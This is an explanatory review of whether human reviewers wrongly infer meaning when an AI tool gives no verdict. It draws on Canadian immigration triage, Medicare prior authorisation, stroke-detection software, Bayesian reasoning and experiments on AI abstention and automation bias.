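# Can training stop human overseers from reading meaning into AI silence?

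## What is AI silence, and what can a reviewer take it to mean?

AI silence occurs when an AI tool gives its human reviewer no verdict on a case, whatever the reason. Suppose a reviewer must decide on 100 grant applications, and an AI tool has already processed them all and marked 40 "recommended". The other 60 carry no mark. The reviewer can read those 60 as if the tool did not exist, or can reason that the tool recommends good applications, so one it did not recommend probably has something wrong with it.

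Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses tools that can approve part of an application but can never refuse one. One of them handles visitor records, which let a visitor stay in Canada longer. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, the tool approves the eligibility of the most routine cases and sends the rest to officers, who approve most of those too. An officer who treated a missing approval as a reason to refuse would mostly be refusing people who are now approved. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the immigration minister, mentions training meant to ensure officers understand that a missing automatic approval is no reason to refuse. The note offers no evidence on whether the training works.

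More depends on that training than the department's paperwork suggests. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) covers two tools that sort work-permit applications, and in it the department argues that tools which only approve cannot themselves cause negative impacts. The argument holds only if officers treat the unapproved files as they would have with no tool at all. If a missing approval makes an officer more suspicious, then a tool that cannot refuse anybody still causes refusals. (These two tools run on rules that staff wrote, with no machine learning, but the officer facing a blank is in the same position either way.)

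### A missing approval, a missing warning and a declared "no view"

The grant reviewer and the Canadian officer both face non-endorsement, which is silence from a tool that approves or recommends some cases. The missing approval can look like a mark against the rest. A newer example is WISeR, a model launched in six American states in January 2026 by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans. Under WISeR, technology companies review requests for certain treatments before Medicare agrees to pay. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* sets the aim of automatic approvals wherever possible and requires a human clinician to review every "non-affirmation", or decision not to approve. So the requests that reach a clinician will tend to be ones the software did not pass. CMS pays the companies,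 which employ the clinicians, a share of the savings from their reviews and penalises them for inappropriate denials, so they have financial reasons both to deny requests and to approve them.

When a tool issues warnings, the absence of one can look like an all-clear. In April 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to health care providers about software that checks brain scans for a large vessel occlusion, a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries and a common cause of stroke. The letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, reminded them that the software is meant to flag suspicious scans so that a doctor gets to them sooner. As Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning* reported, the FDA also pointed out that a blockage may be present even when the software has not flagged it.

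A reviewer who reads too much into silence is therefore too harsh on blank cases when the tool recommends and too lenient on them when it warns. The same training can help in one setting and do harm in the other. "Look harder at anything the tool left blank" is sound advice for a doctor reading brain scans, but it could encourage a visa officer to look for grounds to refuse. Some tools endorse certain cases, flag others and leave the rest blank. A blank from one of these tools is worse than an approval but better than a flag, and how a reviewer interprets it probably depends on which of the two they have just seen.

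Abstention is different again, because the tool displays a message that it gives no view. It is usually part of selective prediction, a design in which the tool withholds predictions that are likely to be wrong or harmful and leaves those cases to the human. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The AI scored each patient from 0 to 100 on three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. In place of a withheld score, the clinician saw the message "the model defers to you", so one patient could have two scores and one deferral.

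Taken literally, a message that the AI has abstained favors neither answer. But Jabbour and colleagues found in an experiment that people who learn of an abstention do not decide as if no AI were involved. Typical evaluations, they note, assume that people do, and simulate the human's decisions on that basis. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), an experimental study with wildlife-conservation data, separates two design choices: whether to reveal what the AI predicted, and whether to tell the person that the system has deferred. Both affect what the person does next, so an abstention with a message and an unexplained blank should count as different treatments even when the same algorithm produced them.

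### Why there is no verdict

A tool may give no verdict for at least five reasons, and they have very different implications for the case.

- The tool detected a fault. In Canada's work-permit tools, known concerns about admissibility (the part of the decision that covers security and criminal checks) are among the criteria that send an application to an officer.
- The prediction was too likely to be wrong. Selective prediction exists for this. Jabbour and colleagues' system withheld every wrong prediction, and also some correct ones, so that about 11% of what it withheld was right. They added the noise on purpose, since no real filter would be perfect.
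- The case was out of scope. Stroke software may not cover every vessel in the brain, according to a summary of the FDA letter by Hayes, a health-technology research firm. A blockage in a vessel outside the software's range raises no flag.
- The tool never processed the case. From 2018 until January 2022, IRCC ran its visitor-visa models only on applications from China and India. An application from Brazil in 2021 had no automatic approval because no model had examined it.
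- The rules forbid a view. IRCC bars its tools from refusing an application or recommending refusal, and CMS does not let technology alone issue a non-affirmation. Under such rules a tool can output only a yes, and everything short of a yes comes out blank.

An application can even reach an officer without an AI approval after the system has selected it for approval. As a check on its system, IRCC sends a certain percentage of the visa applications selected for approval to full human review, according to its *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). Unless something on the file reveals this, the officer sees no approval and can't tell that the system favoured the application. The same document gives, as an example of a simple case, certain clients whom Canada has already approved for a visit in the past ten years, so an applicant may miss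 out on automatic approval merely because this would be their first visit.

All of these look alike to a reviewer. Canada has tried two ways of dealing with that. For visitor visas, it tells officers neither the triage rules nor anything about the system's analysis, according to the government's own impact assessment, cited in *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). But an officer who has to assess eligibility from scratch can still work out that the application was not automatically approved, because automatically approved applications go to officers only for admissibility screening.

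For work permits, the department does the opposite and gives officers a spreadsheet showing the triage result for each application. It trains them not to let the result influence them, and in the user manual IRCC describes the triage bins as administrative groupings that give no guidance on client risk. But if known admissibility concerns help decide which files count as complex, as the department's account of the sorting suggests, then at least some files are in the complex group for a reason that bears on the outcome. An officer who knows this has some grounds to doubt the manual. How much doubt is justified depends on how often each reason for silence occurs among good cases and among bad ones.

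### Changing a belief, or stopping the search

An AI's silence can change what a reviewer believes about a case and how long the reviewer spends on it. The grant reviewer who thinks "probably weak" before opening the file has changed a belief. A radiologist near the end of a shift may form no opinion about an unflagged scan but spend less time on it. The two effects often occur together, but training may change only one of them.

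A reviewer who has been taught that a blank carries no information about the case can accept this, repeat it correctly in a quiz, and still skim the unmarked scans, because the lesson leaves them no more time for the 80 others in the queue. A compulsory checklist has the opposite weakness, because it makes reviewers open every document but does nothing about their suspicion. With non-endorsement, that suspicion may lead a reviewer to read more pages than usual but notice mainly the bad ones.

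The FDA's advice on stroke software is largely about search. According to Hayes's summary, the software doesn't remove any scans from the queue, and when doctors use it as intended, an imaging physician still reads the unflagged scans to the normal standard of care. In its work-permit training, IRCC aims at both effects by telling officers not to let the triage result sway them and never to let the tool's output replace their own assessment. But the spreadsheet with the triage result also contains key details from each application, so that officers don't have to look them up in the case-management system. IRCC states that officers still go through all the relevant information, and perhaps they do, but the convenience of the spreadsheet discourages it.

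Researchers can detect a change of belief by asking reviewers for a probability. To detect a shorter search, they have to record time spent or documents opened, or plant problems and count how many the reviewer finds. Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians to rate the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100 and then choose treatments. But the clinicians had already reviewed the patient's case when the AI's output appeared, so the experiment is informative about beliefs and decisions and much less so about whether silence cuts a search short.

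### The names of the errors

Most research in this area uses the term automation bias, which means relying on a tool's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two forms that it usually takes. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the tool did not point it out. In a commission error, a person follows the tool's wrong advice even though better evidence was available. The brief's account of the UK Post Office scandal fits the second form, though the system was ordinary accounting software. Its faults led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches, because people believed the system despite substantial evidence that it was wrong.

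Silent alarms lead to omission errors, but non-endorsement does not properly fit the category of either omission or commission errors. An officer who refuses a sound visa application because the tool did not approve it has neither missed a problem nor followed bad advice, since the tool gave none. The refusal is closer to what lawyers call an adverse inference, a conclusion against someone based on silence or missing evidence. A study could therefore show that training reduces both omission and commission errors without measuring anything that helps the visa applicant.

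Anchoring is the influence of a previously seen value or answer on a later judgement, even when it is irrelevant. A person who has just seen a high number tends to give a higher estimate of something unrelated to it. A blank is not strictly an anchor, because it is not a number, but it might work like one if the reviewer takes it as a provisional "probably not" before reading the file and then adjusts that view too little. The comparison is useful mainly because psychologists have tried to reduce anchoring with warnings and lessons, the same kind of remedy that IRCC uses. Such remedies are called debiasing.

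### What a fair test of training would need

To test whether training stops reviewers from reading meaning into silence, a study needs cases where the tool gives no verdict, a comparison in which reviewers judge without any AI, and both a trained and an untrained group. Studies of AI advice often lack cases without a verdict because their tools always give an answer. Learning to resist wrong advice does not by itself teach a reviewer how to respond when the tool gives no advice.

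The comparison without AI is needed because unmarked cases may really be worse than marked ones. In an invented example, untrained reviewers reject 27 of the 60 unmarked grant applications. If similar reviewers who never saw the tool reject 18 of the same 60, the blank has probably added nine rejections. If trained reviewers reject 21, training has removed six of the nine. If they reject 12, training has gone too far, and reviewers are accepting applications they would have rejected without the tool. Without the figure of 18, a fall from 27 to 12 would look like a success. It also helps to know which of the 60 deserved rejection, since the extra rejections could be the right ones.

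Jabbour and colleagues come close to this design. Their 259 clinicians each judged three patients without AI and then six with it. They were randomly assigned to see all the AI's predictions (125 clinicians) or to use a version that could defer (134). But everyone in the deferral group first had to tick a box confirming that, when the AI defers, it "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that the clinician should decide alone. This was brief training in how to interpret silence, and because everyone in the group received it, the experiment cannot show what effect it had.

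Canada has both AI silence and reviewer training on a national scale. IRCC says it checks the quality of its work-permit tools by monitoring whether officers reach the same positive decisions as the tools. This tests the approvals, but it cannot show whether officers refuse more of the unapproved files than they would have if no tool had sorted them. Testing that would require giving officers a sample of files with no trace of the sorting.

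Few studies have all three features. Much of the usable evidence comes from experiments that lack one of them, or from research on people in a comparable position, such as jurors whom a judge has told not to infer anything from a defendant's silence.

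## When is an AI's silence really evidence?

An AI's silence is evidence about a case if the tool goes silent more often on bad cases than on good ones, or the other way round. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, shows how strong that evidence is. It is simplest in odds. If 10% of grant applications are unsound, meaning that they contain a fault that ought to sink them, the odds that any one of them is unsound are 1 to 9. A reviewer who learns that the tool gave no verdict should then multiply:

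odds after silence = odds before silence × likelihood ratio of silence

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the tool is silent on an unsound application, divided by the probability that it is silent on a sound one. Silence counts against the application if the ratio is above 1, counts in its favour if the ratio is below 1, and leaves the odds unchanged if the ratio is exactly 1. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), an economics paper on how to interpret other people's information, calls these bad, good and neutral news. In one of its examples of good news, which is in effect a silent alarm, a system with an unknown failure rate gets through a period without failing.

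### Four tools and one pile of applications

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 applications, 100 are unsound. An AI tool endorses 80% of the sound ones and, by mistake, 10% of the unsound ones. That leaves 180 sound and 90 unsound applications unendorsed, so the tool's silence about an application raises the chance that it is unsound from 10% to 33%.

Now suppose the same tool examines only a random half of the pile, and the reviewer isn't told which half. The blanks then include everything in the unexamined half, and in total there are 540 sound and 95 unsound applications among them. The chance that a blank has a fault is 15%.

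If a coin toss decides which applications go unmarked, silence is equally common among sound and unsound ones, so the chance that an unmarked application is unsound stays at 10%. An alarm that catches 80% of unsound applications and falsely flags 10% of sound ones lowers that chance to about 2.4%, because out of 1,000 applications it leaves 20 unsound and 810 sound ones unmarked.

| Source of the silence | Silent on unsound | Silent on sound | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a fault after silence |
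|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that endorses | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 33% |
| Same tool, random half examined | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 15% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 1 | 10% |
| Alarm | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 2.4% |

"Ignore silence" is correct advice only for the coin toss. In the other three rows, reviewers should give silence its proper weight, and training should be judged by whether it brings them closer to that weight. Even with the endorsing tool, that weight is modest. Two thirds of the applications it leaves blank are sound, so a blank is a decent reason to read an application more carefully, but not a strong enough one to reject it.

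Someone who trusts a tool's approvals cannot consistently disregard its blanks. The endorsing tool approves 730 applications, of which 10 are unsound, so an approval lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 1.4%. The other 90 unsound applications are among those it left blank, so a blank raises the chance of a fault above 10%. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) examines the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The simplest reason to distrust the motto is that when finding something would have been evidence, failing to find it is evidence too, though often very weak.

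That makes it somewhat harder to accept the Canadian lesson that a missing approval is no reason to refuse, since the department itself relies on the approvals. The lesson can be right if it means that a missing approval is nowhere near enough reason to refuse, but a missing approval does carry some information, at least for an officer who has not yet opened the file.

### What makes the ratio larger or smaller

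Silence is stronger evidence when coverage is higher. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir illustrate this with a staff picnic in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (2005). The organiser reports that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". This report is worthless if nobody has replied yet, but if everyone has replied, Smith is coming. In between, confidence that he is coming should rise with the number of replies. The same applies to the endorsing tool. If it examines a randomly chosen share *c* of the applications, the likelihood ratio of a blank is (1 − 0.1*c*) ÷ (1 − 0.8*c*). The chance of a fault given a blank is 27% with 90% coverage and 11% with 10% coverage.

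The formula also covers a tool that examines everything but hides a random tenth of its approvals as a quality check, much as Canada does with some visa applications. The blank pile then includes some applications that the tool favoured, so the chance that an application in that pile has a fault drops from 33% to 27%. Hiding more approvals would make blanks even less informative, but would give officers more work.

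The tool's strictness also matters. A very strict tool might endorse only 5% of sound applications and 1% of unsound ones. Of the applications it leaves blank, 10.4% are unsound, barely more than in the whole pile, because it leaves nearly all of them blank. Milgrom makes a similar point about sealed-bid auctions. A bidder who wins with a very high bid learns little from the fact that rivals bid less, but one who wins with a low bid learns that nobody else valued the prize highly.

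A blank from a better tool, on the other hand, is stronger evidence that an application is unsound. If the tool endorsed 98% of sound applications instead of the original 80%, then 83% of the applications it left blank would be unsound. So a lesson about what silence means can go out of date when the software is updated. Reviewers who learned to give a blank little weight when the tool was crude would give it too little after the upgrade, even though their screens might look the same.

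When a tool both endorses and warns, a blank can count for an application, against it, or neither. Suppose one tool combines the endorsements and the alarm above. It endorses 80% of sound applications and flags 10%, and it endorses 10% of unsound applications and flags 80%. It therefore leaves 10% of each group blank. The ratio is 1, so a blank from this tool deserves no weight, even though its approvals and flags are both highly informative. Small changes to either threshold would move the ratio away from 1.

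Where faults are rare, an AI's honest "I don't know" makes a fault more likely. Suppose 10% of applications are unsound, and a tool estimates each application's chance of being unsound and announces "no view" whenever that estimate is between 30% and 70%. If its estimates are accurate, between 30% and 70% of the applications it abstains on are unsound. Telling people that the answer could go either way, as clinicians who saw an AI defer were told, is true but leaves out this increase over the usual rate.

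The starting rate of faults also matters. If only 1% of applications are unsound, the endorsing tool's silence is still 4.5 times as likely for an unsound application as for a sound one, but it raises the chance of a fault only to about 4%. A reviewer who remembers the ratio but forgets how rare faults are will be far too harsh.

All these figures apply to a reviewer who has not opened the file. Suppose the tool left an application blank because the budget was missing. A reviewer who marks the application down for the missing budget and again for the blank has counted one fault twice. If the tool applies fixed rules to facts that the reviewer can also see and weighs correctly, the blank adds no information after a full reading. This is probably the best defence of the Canadian instruction to work-permit officers, since staff wrote the rules and officers have the file. The defence is weaker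 for a machine-learning tool, which may have picked up a pattern from thousands of past cases that a reviewer couldn't find in any single file. The argument also doesn't apply when a reviewer is deciding which files to read closely, because that decision comes before the reading.

### When somebody chooses to stay silent

Economists have studied a harsher version of the problem, in which the silent party knows the answer and has a stake in what others conclude. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that if that party could show good news at no cost, others should read its silence as bad news.

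Suppose a seller knows that a product has a quality of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally likely, and can either prove the number or say nothing. Buyers who hear nothing might begin by assuming the average, 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 then gain by proving it. That leaves the 1s, 2s and 3s among the silent, with an average of 2, so the 3s gain by speaking up. The average among the silent falls to 1.5, and the 2s speak up too. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain, so buyers can safely treat silence as a 1. Economists call this process unraveling.

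Milgrom proves a more general version. A salesman has data about a product and may conceal any of it but may not lie. He can always reveal everything, so he conceals data only if the buyer will then think at least as well of the product as the full data would justify. But a rational buyer's estimates must be right on average, so if they are never too low, they are never too high either. The salesman therefore in effect discloses everything that matters. He does so because the buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld must be very unfavourable.

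The proof depends on the strong assumptions that disclosure costs nothing and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises later work on what happens without them. If disclosure is costly, sellers whose news is below some threshold keep quiet, including some whose news is not terrible. If buyers are unsure whether the seller knows anything, as in a 1985 model by Ronald Dye, they can't tell whether a silent seller is withholding news or has none, and unraveling stops partway. The tool that examines only half the pile creates the same doubt, because a blank can mean either that it examined an item and did not approve it or that it never examined the item.

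Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman presents the best ones, and the buyer concludes only that the rest are no better than the worst of those presented. This is a good model of a tool with a quota. If a grant tool may recommend only 40 applications, the one it ranked 41st gets a blank. The blank implies only that the application ranked below 40th, and in a strong year it may still be excellent.

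Extreme skepticism is the right attitude to Milgrom's salesman when he doesn't mention the engine, because he responds to a buyer's suspicion by revealing more, which eventually makes the suspicion correct. AI tools with a fixed threshold don't respond to suspicion. The endorsing tool will go on leaving 180 sound applications unmarked however suspicious the reviewers become, and so will any tool built the same way, such as one that issues a recommendation only below a risk cut-off. Reviewers who treated every blank from the endorsing tool as a bad application would be wrong twice as often as they were right.

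### Do people read too much into silence?

In laboratory experiments, people often read too little into silence, even where, according to theory, they should be most suspicious. Those who warn reviewers about missing approvals seem to assume that reviewers will read too much into them.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the disclosure theory with a simple game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it, and the receiver then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unraveling was incomplete. Jin and colleagues also asked both sides what they believed. Senders withheld more when they expected to gain more from it, and their beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average. Receivers' actions matched their stated beliefs, but many receivers were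 "insufficiently skeptical" about what they had not been shown.

Receivers acted on what they believed, so their mistake was apparently in the belief itself. They underestimated how bad the hidden information was. This is evidence about how people interpret a withheld endorsement, since the sender could have shown good news and did not. But the sender was a person with a motive to hide bad news. Receivers should find that kind of silence easier to interpret than silence caused by a software threshold, and many still misread it.

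Receivers' motives also affect how they interpret silence. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2025) had people play disclosure games in which the hidden information was sometimes neutral and sometimes relevant to the receiver's self-image. Receivers were significantly less skeptical of silence than with neutral information when the skeptical conclusion would have been unflattering to them, but no more skeptical when it would have been flattering. An officer judging a stranger's visa application is probably closer to the neutral condition, although one who takes pride in catching bad applications might not be.

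People interpret silence better when the source is familiar. In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) asked 95 students to rate, from 0 to 100, whether a fictional applicant, James, should get a place to study mathematics at university. Some then read a reference that praised only his punctuality and smart appearance. Ratings fell when the reference came from the teacher who had taught him maths throughout his final school courses, but did not reliably change when it came from a tutor who met him once a term. When the teacher had already praised James's mathematical ability, the remark about punctuality raised the ratings.

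This is consistent with the likelihood ratio. A maths teacher would be expected to mention that a pupil is good at maths, so the omission is informative, while a tutor who hardly knows the pupil might leave it out either way. The evidence for a difference between teacher and tutor was not very strong, though, because it was statistically significant only on a one-sided test. Harris and colleagues also asked the students how likely each referee was to leave out James's ability if he was good at maths and if he was not. Of the 62 students who had read only the faint praise and answered the question, 58 thought the omission was more likely if he was not. Most of those with the tutor's letter must therefore have seen some meaning in the omission, but it did not change their ratings much.

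Hahn and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to the source when they asked 72 students to judge conclusions drawn from a library catalogue, a train timetable, a newspaper archive and hospital notes. The students always found conclusions based on something the source had not stated less convincing than those based on an explicit positive statement. Their ratings also depended on whether the missing entry was positive or negative. If the catalogue did not list a book as on the shelf, they rated the conclusion that it was absent 4.0 out of 10. If the catalogue did not list it as absent, they rated the conclusion that it was on the shelf 6.2. For the timetable and the hospital notes, a missing positive entry carried more weight than a missing negative one, so people do not seem to interpret all missing entries by the same rule.

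Hsu, Horng and colleagues (2017) ran the most direct test of whether people weigh absence rationally, in *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*. In two experiments they varied how much people should expect an event to be absent, then asked whether its absence was a coincidence or part of a real pattern. An absence is stronger evidence when the event ought to have appeared by now than when the event is rare anyway, and people's judgements were consistent with a simple Bayesian model of this reasoning. *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, an earlier paper by Hsu and Griffiths (2016), suggests that a learner who never hears a construction has evidence that it is ungrammatical if the sentences are a fair sample of the grammatical ones. Without that assumption, the gap may mean nothing. People can only weigh an absence well if they have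 some idea of how the sample came about, and an officer doesn't have this when the department keeps its triage rules secret.

People may also fail to notice the absence at all. *Making Absence Visible* (2026) reviews evidence that people detect present cues more readily than missing ones, and often overlook missing information unless something guides them to it. *Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception* offers the explanation that judging something to be absent requires reasoning that you would have detected it if it were there, which takes more effort than seeing it. Reviewers of AI output may be less prone to this, because a blank in a column full of "recommended" labels is much easier to spot than a topic missing from a letter. But when an alarm stays silent, there may be no such column, only an ordinary scan with nothing marked on it.

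None of these experiments used an AI tool, and most relied on students or on games with simple rules, but they are enough to reject the assumption that people always read too much into silence. The same person can read too much into one blank and too little into another. For example, a reviewer who finds blanks vaguely suspicious might assume that each one has a 20% chance of a fault. With the endorsing tool the true figure is 33%, so this reviewer is too trusting. With the coin toss it is 10%, so the reviewer is too harsh. With the alarm it is 2.4%, so the reviewer has raised the estimate when silence should have lowered it.

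Jin and colleagues found the lack of skepticism "in the absence of repeated feedback", which suggests that people might learn how much weight to give silence if they repeatedly found out what had gone unsaid. Few reviewers get that feedback. A visa officer who refuses an applicant will seldom find out whether that person would have obeyed the terms of the visa, and a reviewer who turns down a grant application never sees the research the grant would have paid for.

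## Do people draw conclusions from what an AI leaves unmarked?

Jabbour and colleagues ran the closest test so far, an experiment on declared abstentions. Clinicians became more likely to leave an illness untreated when the AI abstained on it, even though they had just confirmed in a compulsory quiz question that an abstention was neutral.

The 259 clinicians, from hospitals in nine American states, made three separate decisions about each patient, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these or none. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish which illnesses were present.

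The AI made 135 predictions, three for each of 45 patients. The main results concern only 28 of these, which the researchers picked because the AI did badly on them. One group of clinicians saw the AI's scores for those 28, which were mostly wrong. The other group saw deferrals instead, but still saw the AI's more reliable scores for the same patient. The baseline is how clinicians decided on the same 28 questions with no AI.

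| | No AI | Wrong AI scores shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

(Each row comes from a separate statistical model, so the rows don't combine exactly.)

Hiding the wrong scores brought false positives (unneeded treatments) back to their level without AI, but it did not reduce undertreatment. Clinicians missed 31 of every 100 needed treatments when they worked alone and 42 when the AI deferred. That rise is statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% is not. Jabbour and colleagues note that in acute respiratory failure a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

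### Did "defers to you" become "probably not"?

The obvious interpretation is that clinicians took the deferral to mean that the AI didn't endorse the diagnosis. Someone who sees a high score for pneumonia and no score for heart failure may conclude that the AI looked for heart failure and didn't find it. The quiz tested for this mistake by offering three meanings for a deferral, including that the AI "does not believe the patient has the condition". Clinicians had to choose the neutral meaning to continue the survey, and they could reread the instructions at any time. If they still treated a deferral as a "no", the instruction lost its effect within minutes, even though it was clear and they had understood it well enough to pass a test on it.

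The treatment figures give some reason to doubt that clinicians took a deferral for a "no". If they had, they should have ordered fewer treatments of every kind, including unneeded ones. To raise misses from 31% to 42%, they would have had to drop about one in six of the treatments they would otherwise have ordered. Dropping the same share of unneeded treatments would have cut the rate of unneeded treatment from 40% to about 34%, but it was 41%. The margin of error on that figure is very wide (19% to 68%), and for diagnoses rather than treatments, false positives were slightly lower than without AI. So clinicians may still have leaned toward "no", but they may also have become worse at telling who needed treatment.

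The order of each clinician's nine patients is another problem. The three without AI always came first, and by the eighth patient a clinician may be tired and leave a box unticked. Misses rose by 10 points in one AI group and 11 in the other, and fatigue alone could have produced such similar rises. A third group that judged all nine patients without AI would have shown whether it did. Comparing the two AI groups avoids this problem, because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random and both groups saw their AI cases at the same stage. But it shows only that a deferral led to about as many misses as a wrong score did.

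Jabbour and colleagues suggest availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely because it comes to mind easily. A pneumonia score on the screen makes the clinician think about pneumonia and give less thought to heart failure. The clinician may also be reasoning more rationally. If the AI's score points to pneumonia, that already explains the patient's breathlessness, so there is less reason to look for a second cause. In either case, the clinician has concluded nothing from what the AI left unmarked, so teaching clinicians what deferrals mean would not address the problem.

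Deferrals may also have made the clinicians less confident. They rated patients as slightly more difficult when the AI deferred (an average of 1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI), and a doctor who is less sure of a diagnosis may hold off on treatment.

By a rough estimate, a deferral was a reason to suspect the illness more, at least before reading the file, which makes it stranger that the clinicians suspected it less. About nine in ten of the withheld predictions were wrong, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold. They had also set the AI's cut-offs so that it flagged about as many patients for each illness as actually had it. Such cut-offs produce roughly as many misses as false alarms, so perhaps half of the withheld illnesses were present, though with just 28 withheld predictions the true share could be some way from half. By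 comparison, in the hospital data behind the cut-offs, only 31% of patients had pneumonia, 22% had heart failure and 8% had COPD.

They could hardly have known that, since nobody told them how the filter worked. A real hospital's filter also couldn't use the true diagnosis, so it would withhold a different mix of predictions, and the 42% figure may not apply.

### Did experience with such tools help?

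Misses rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who said they had never used a clinical decision support tool in their practice, and by 2 points among the 78 who said they had. The difference would be encouraging for training if it meant that people learn not to read meaning into deferrals.

The evidence for that is weak. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers ran no significance tests because the groups were too small. Only 37 of the experienced clinicians were in the deferral group, and nearly half of them said they rarely or never used such tools. The experienced clinicians also missed more treatments to begin with, 35% compared with 30% for the others, which accounts for part of the difference in the rise. After a deferral, the experienced clinicians missed 37% and the others missed 43%.

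Experienced clinicians were also more likely to be male, older, and physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Being a physician probably doesn't explain their advantage, because misses rose by 11 points among all physicians and by 10 among the others. Age or some unmeasured difference might explain it. For example, people who choose to work with software may be better at ignoring it.

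The appendix discloses that, because of a fault in the survey, some clinicians saw the same patient twice, first without AI and later with it. The results did not change when the researchers reran the analysis without the second encounters. They also excluded 13 people who had finished unusually fast at an odd hour and did not reply to a request to verify their medical training. The main outcome they had registered in advance was diagnostic accuracy, but the paper's headline figures are for treatments. The trends were similar for both.

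Despite these limits, the result is decent evidence that a deferral differs from having no AI, and weaker evidence that people take a deferral to mean "no". Misses rose among practising clinicians doing a realistic task, after an instruction that most hospitals would consider thorough. Without the quiz question, misses might have been higher.

### One hidden answer, or a gap in a list

An earlier experiment found that telling people that an AI had deferred to them made them more accurate. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues asked 198 people, recruited online, whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. This can be hard because the animals may be far away, camouflaged or half out of the frame. The AI was unsure enough to defer on all 80 photographs, but the participants didn't know that.

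Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a message that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction and 20 with both. They were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when told only that the AI had deferred, a small but statistically significant improvement. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took the deferral to mean that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. They did not record how long people spent on each photograph, which would have helped to test this.

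Seeing the AI's prediction had the opposite effect. On photographs that the AI got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance, compared with an average of 50.6% in the other conditions. The AI and the participants tended to find the same photographs hard, so its wrong predictions tended to come on the photographs that people were least able to judge for themselves. This harm is the main argument for letting an AI abstain, and Jabbour and colleagues found the same harm from wrong scores.

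The two experiments differ most in what the screen still showed when the AI deferred. A participant looking at a photograph of grassland had one question to answer, so a deferral left no other AI answer about that photograph to look at. A clinician had three questions about the same patient, and the AI usually answered one or two of them, so a deferral appeared beside answers that could readily explain the symptoms. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that findings from the simpler setting do not transfer directly to theirs.

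A test of this explanation would keep the patients the same and vary the list. Some clinicians would see a deferral on heart failure alongside a score for pneumonia, and others would see only the deferral. If misses rose only in the first group, the neighbouring score would be the cause. Until someone runs this test, the difference between the studies could also come from the participants (specialists in one and members of the public in the other) or from the task.

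The two studies also have different baselines. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians judged their first three patients before they had heard of the AI. The participants in the photograph study already knew about the AI and had practised with it on ten examples, and a photograph with no message was one of several kinds they saw. So the 58.4% is closer to people's accuracy when they face an unexplained blank than to their accuracy without AI, and some of the 3.5-point gain may come from replacing that blank with an explanation. That would be encouraging for designers, but the study had no group that had never heard of the AI, so we can't tell how much of the gain, if any, came from this.

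Accuracy can also hide a bias toward one answer. About half of the photographs contained an animal, so a person who became more likely to answer "no animal" would miss more animals but report fewer that weren't there, and could end up with the same score. Jabbour and colleagues found their effect only after they separated these two kinds of error.

Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results will hold for other data, other uses of AI or other levels of expertise. They gave the survey to two experts on the Serengeti photographs, and a notice of deferral helped both, but two people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

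In a third study of abstention, people could not easily mistake silence for a "no". Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, showed people phrases written by shoppers and asked whether each described a laptop or a jacket. Some were obvious, but others, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand", could have described either. On the ambiguous phrases, one group saw correct suggestions from the software, one saw wrong suggestions and one saw that the software had abstained.

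The 108 participants whose answers counted labelled 76% of the ambiguous phrases correctly when the software's suggestions were correct, 69% when it abstained and 42% when its suggestions were wrong. The difference between 76% and 69% was not statistically significant, so abstaining did little harm to accuracy and avoided the much larger drop from wrong suggestions. Participants also rated the abstaining software no less competent or trustworthy than the software that made suggestions.

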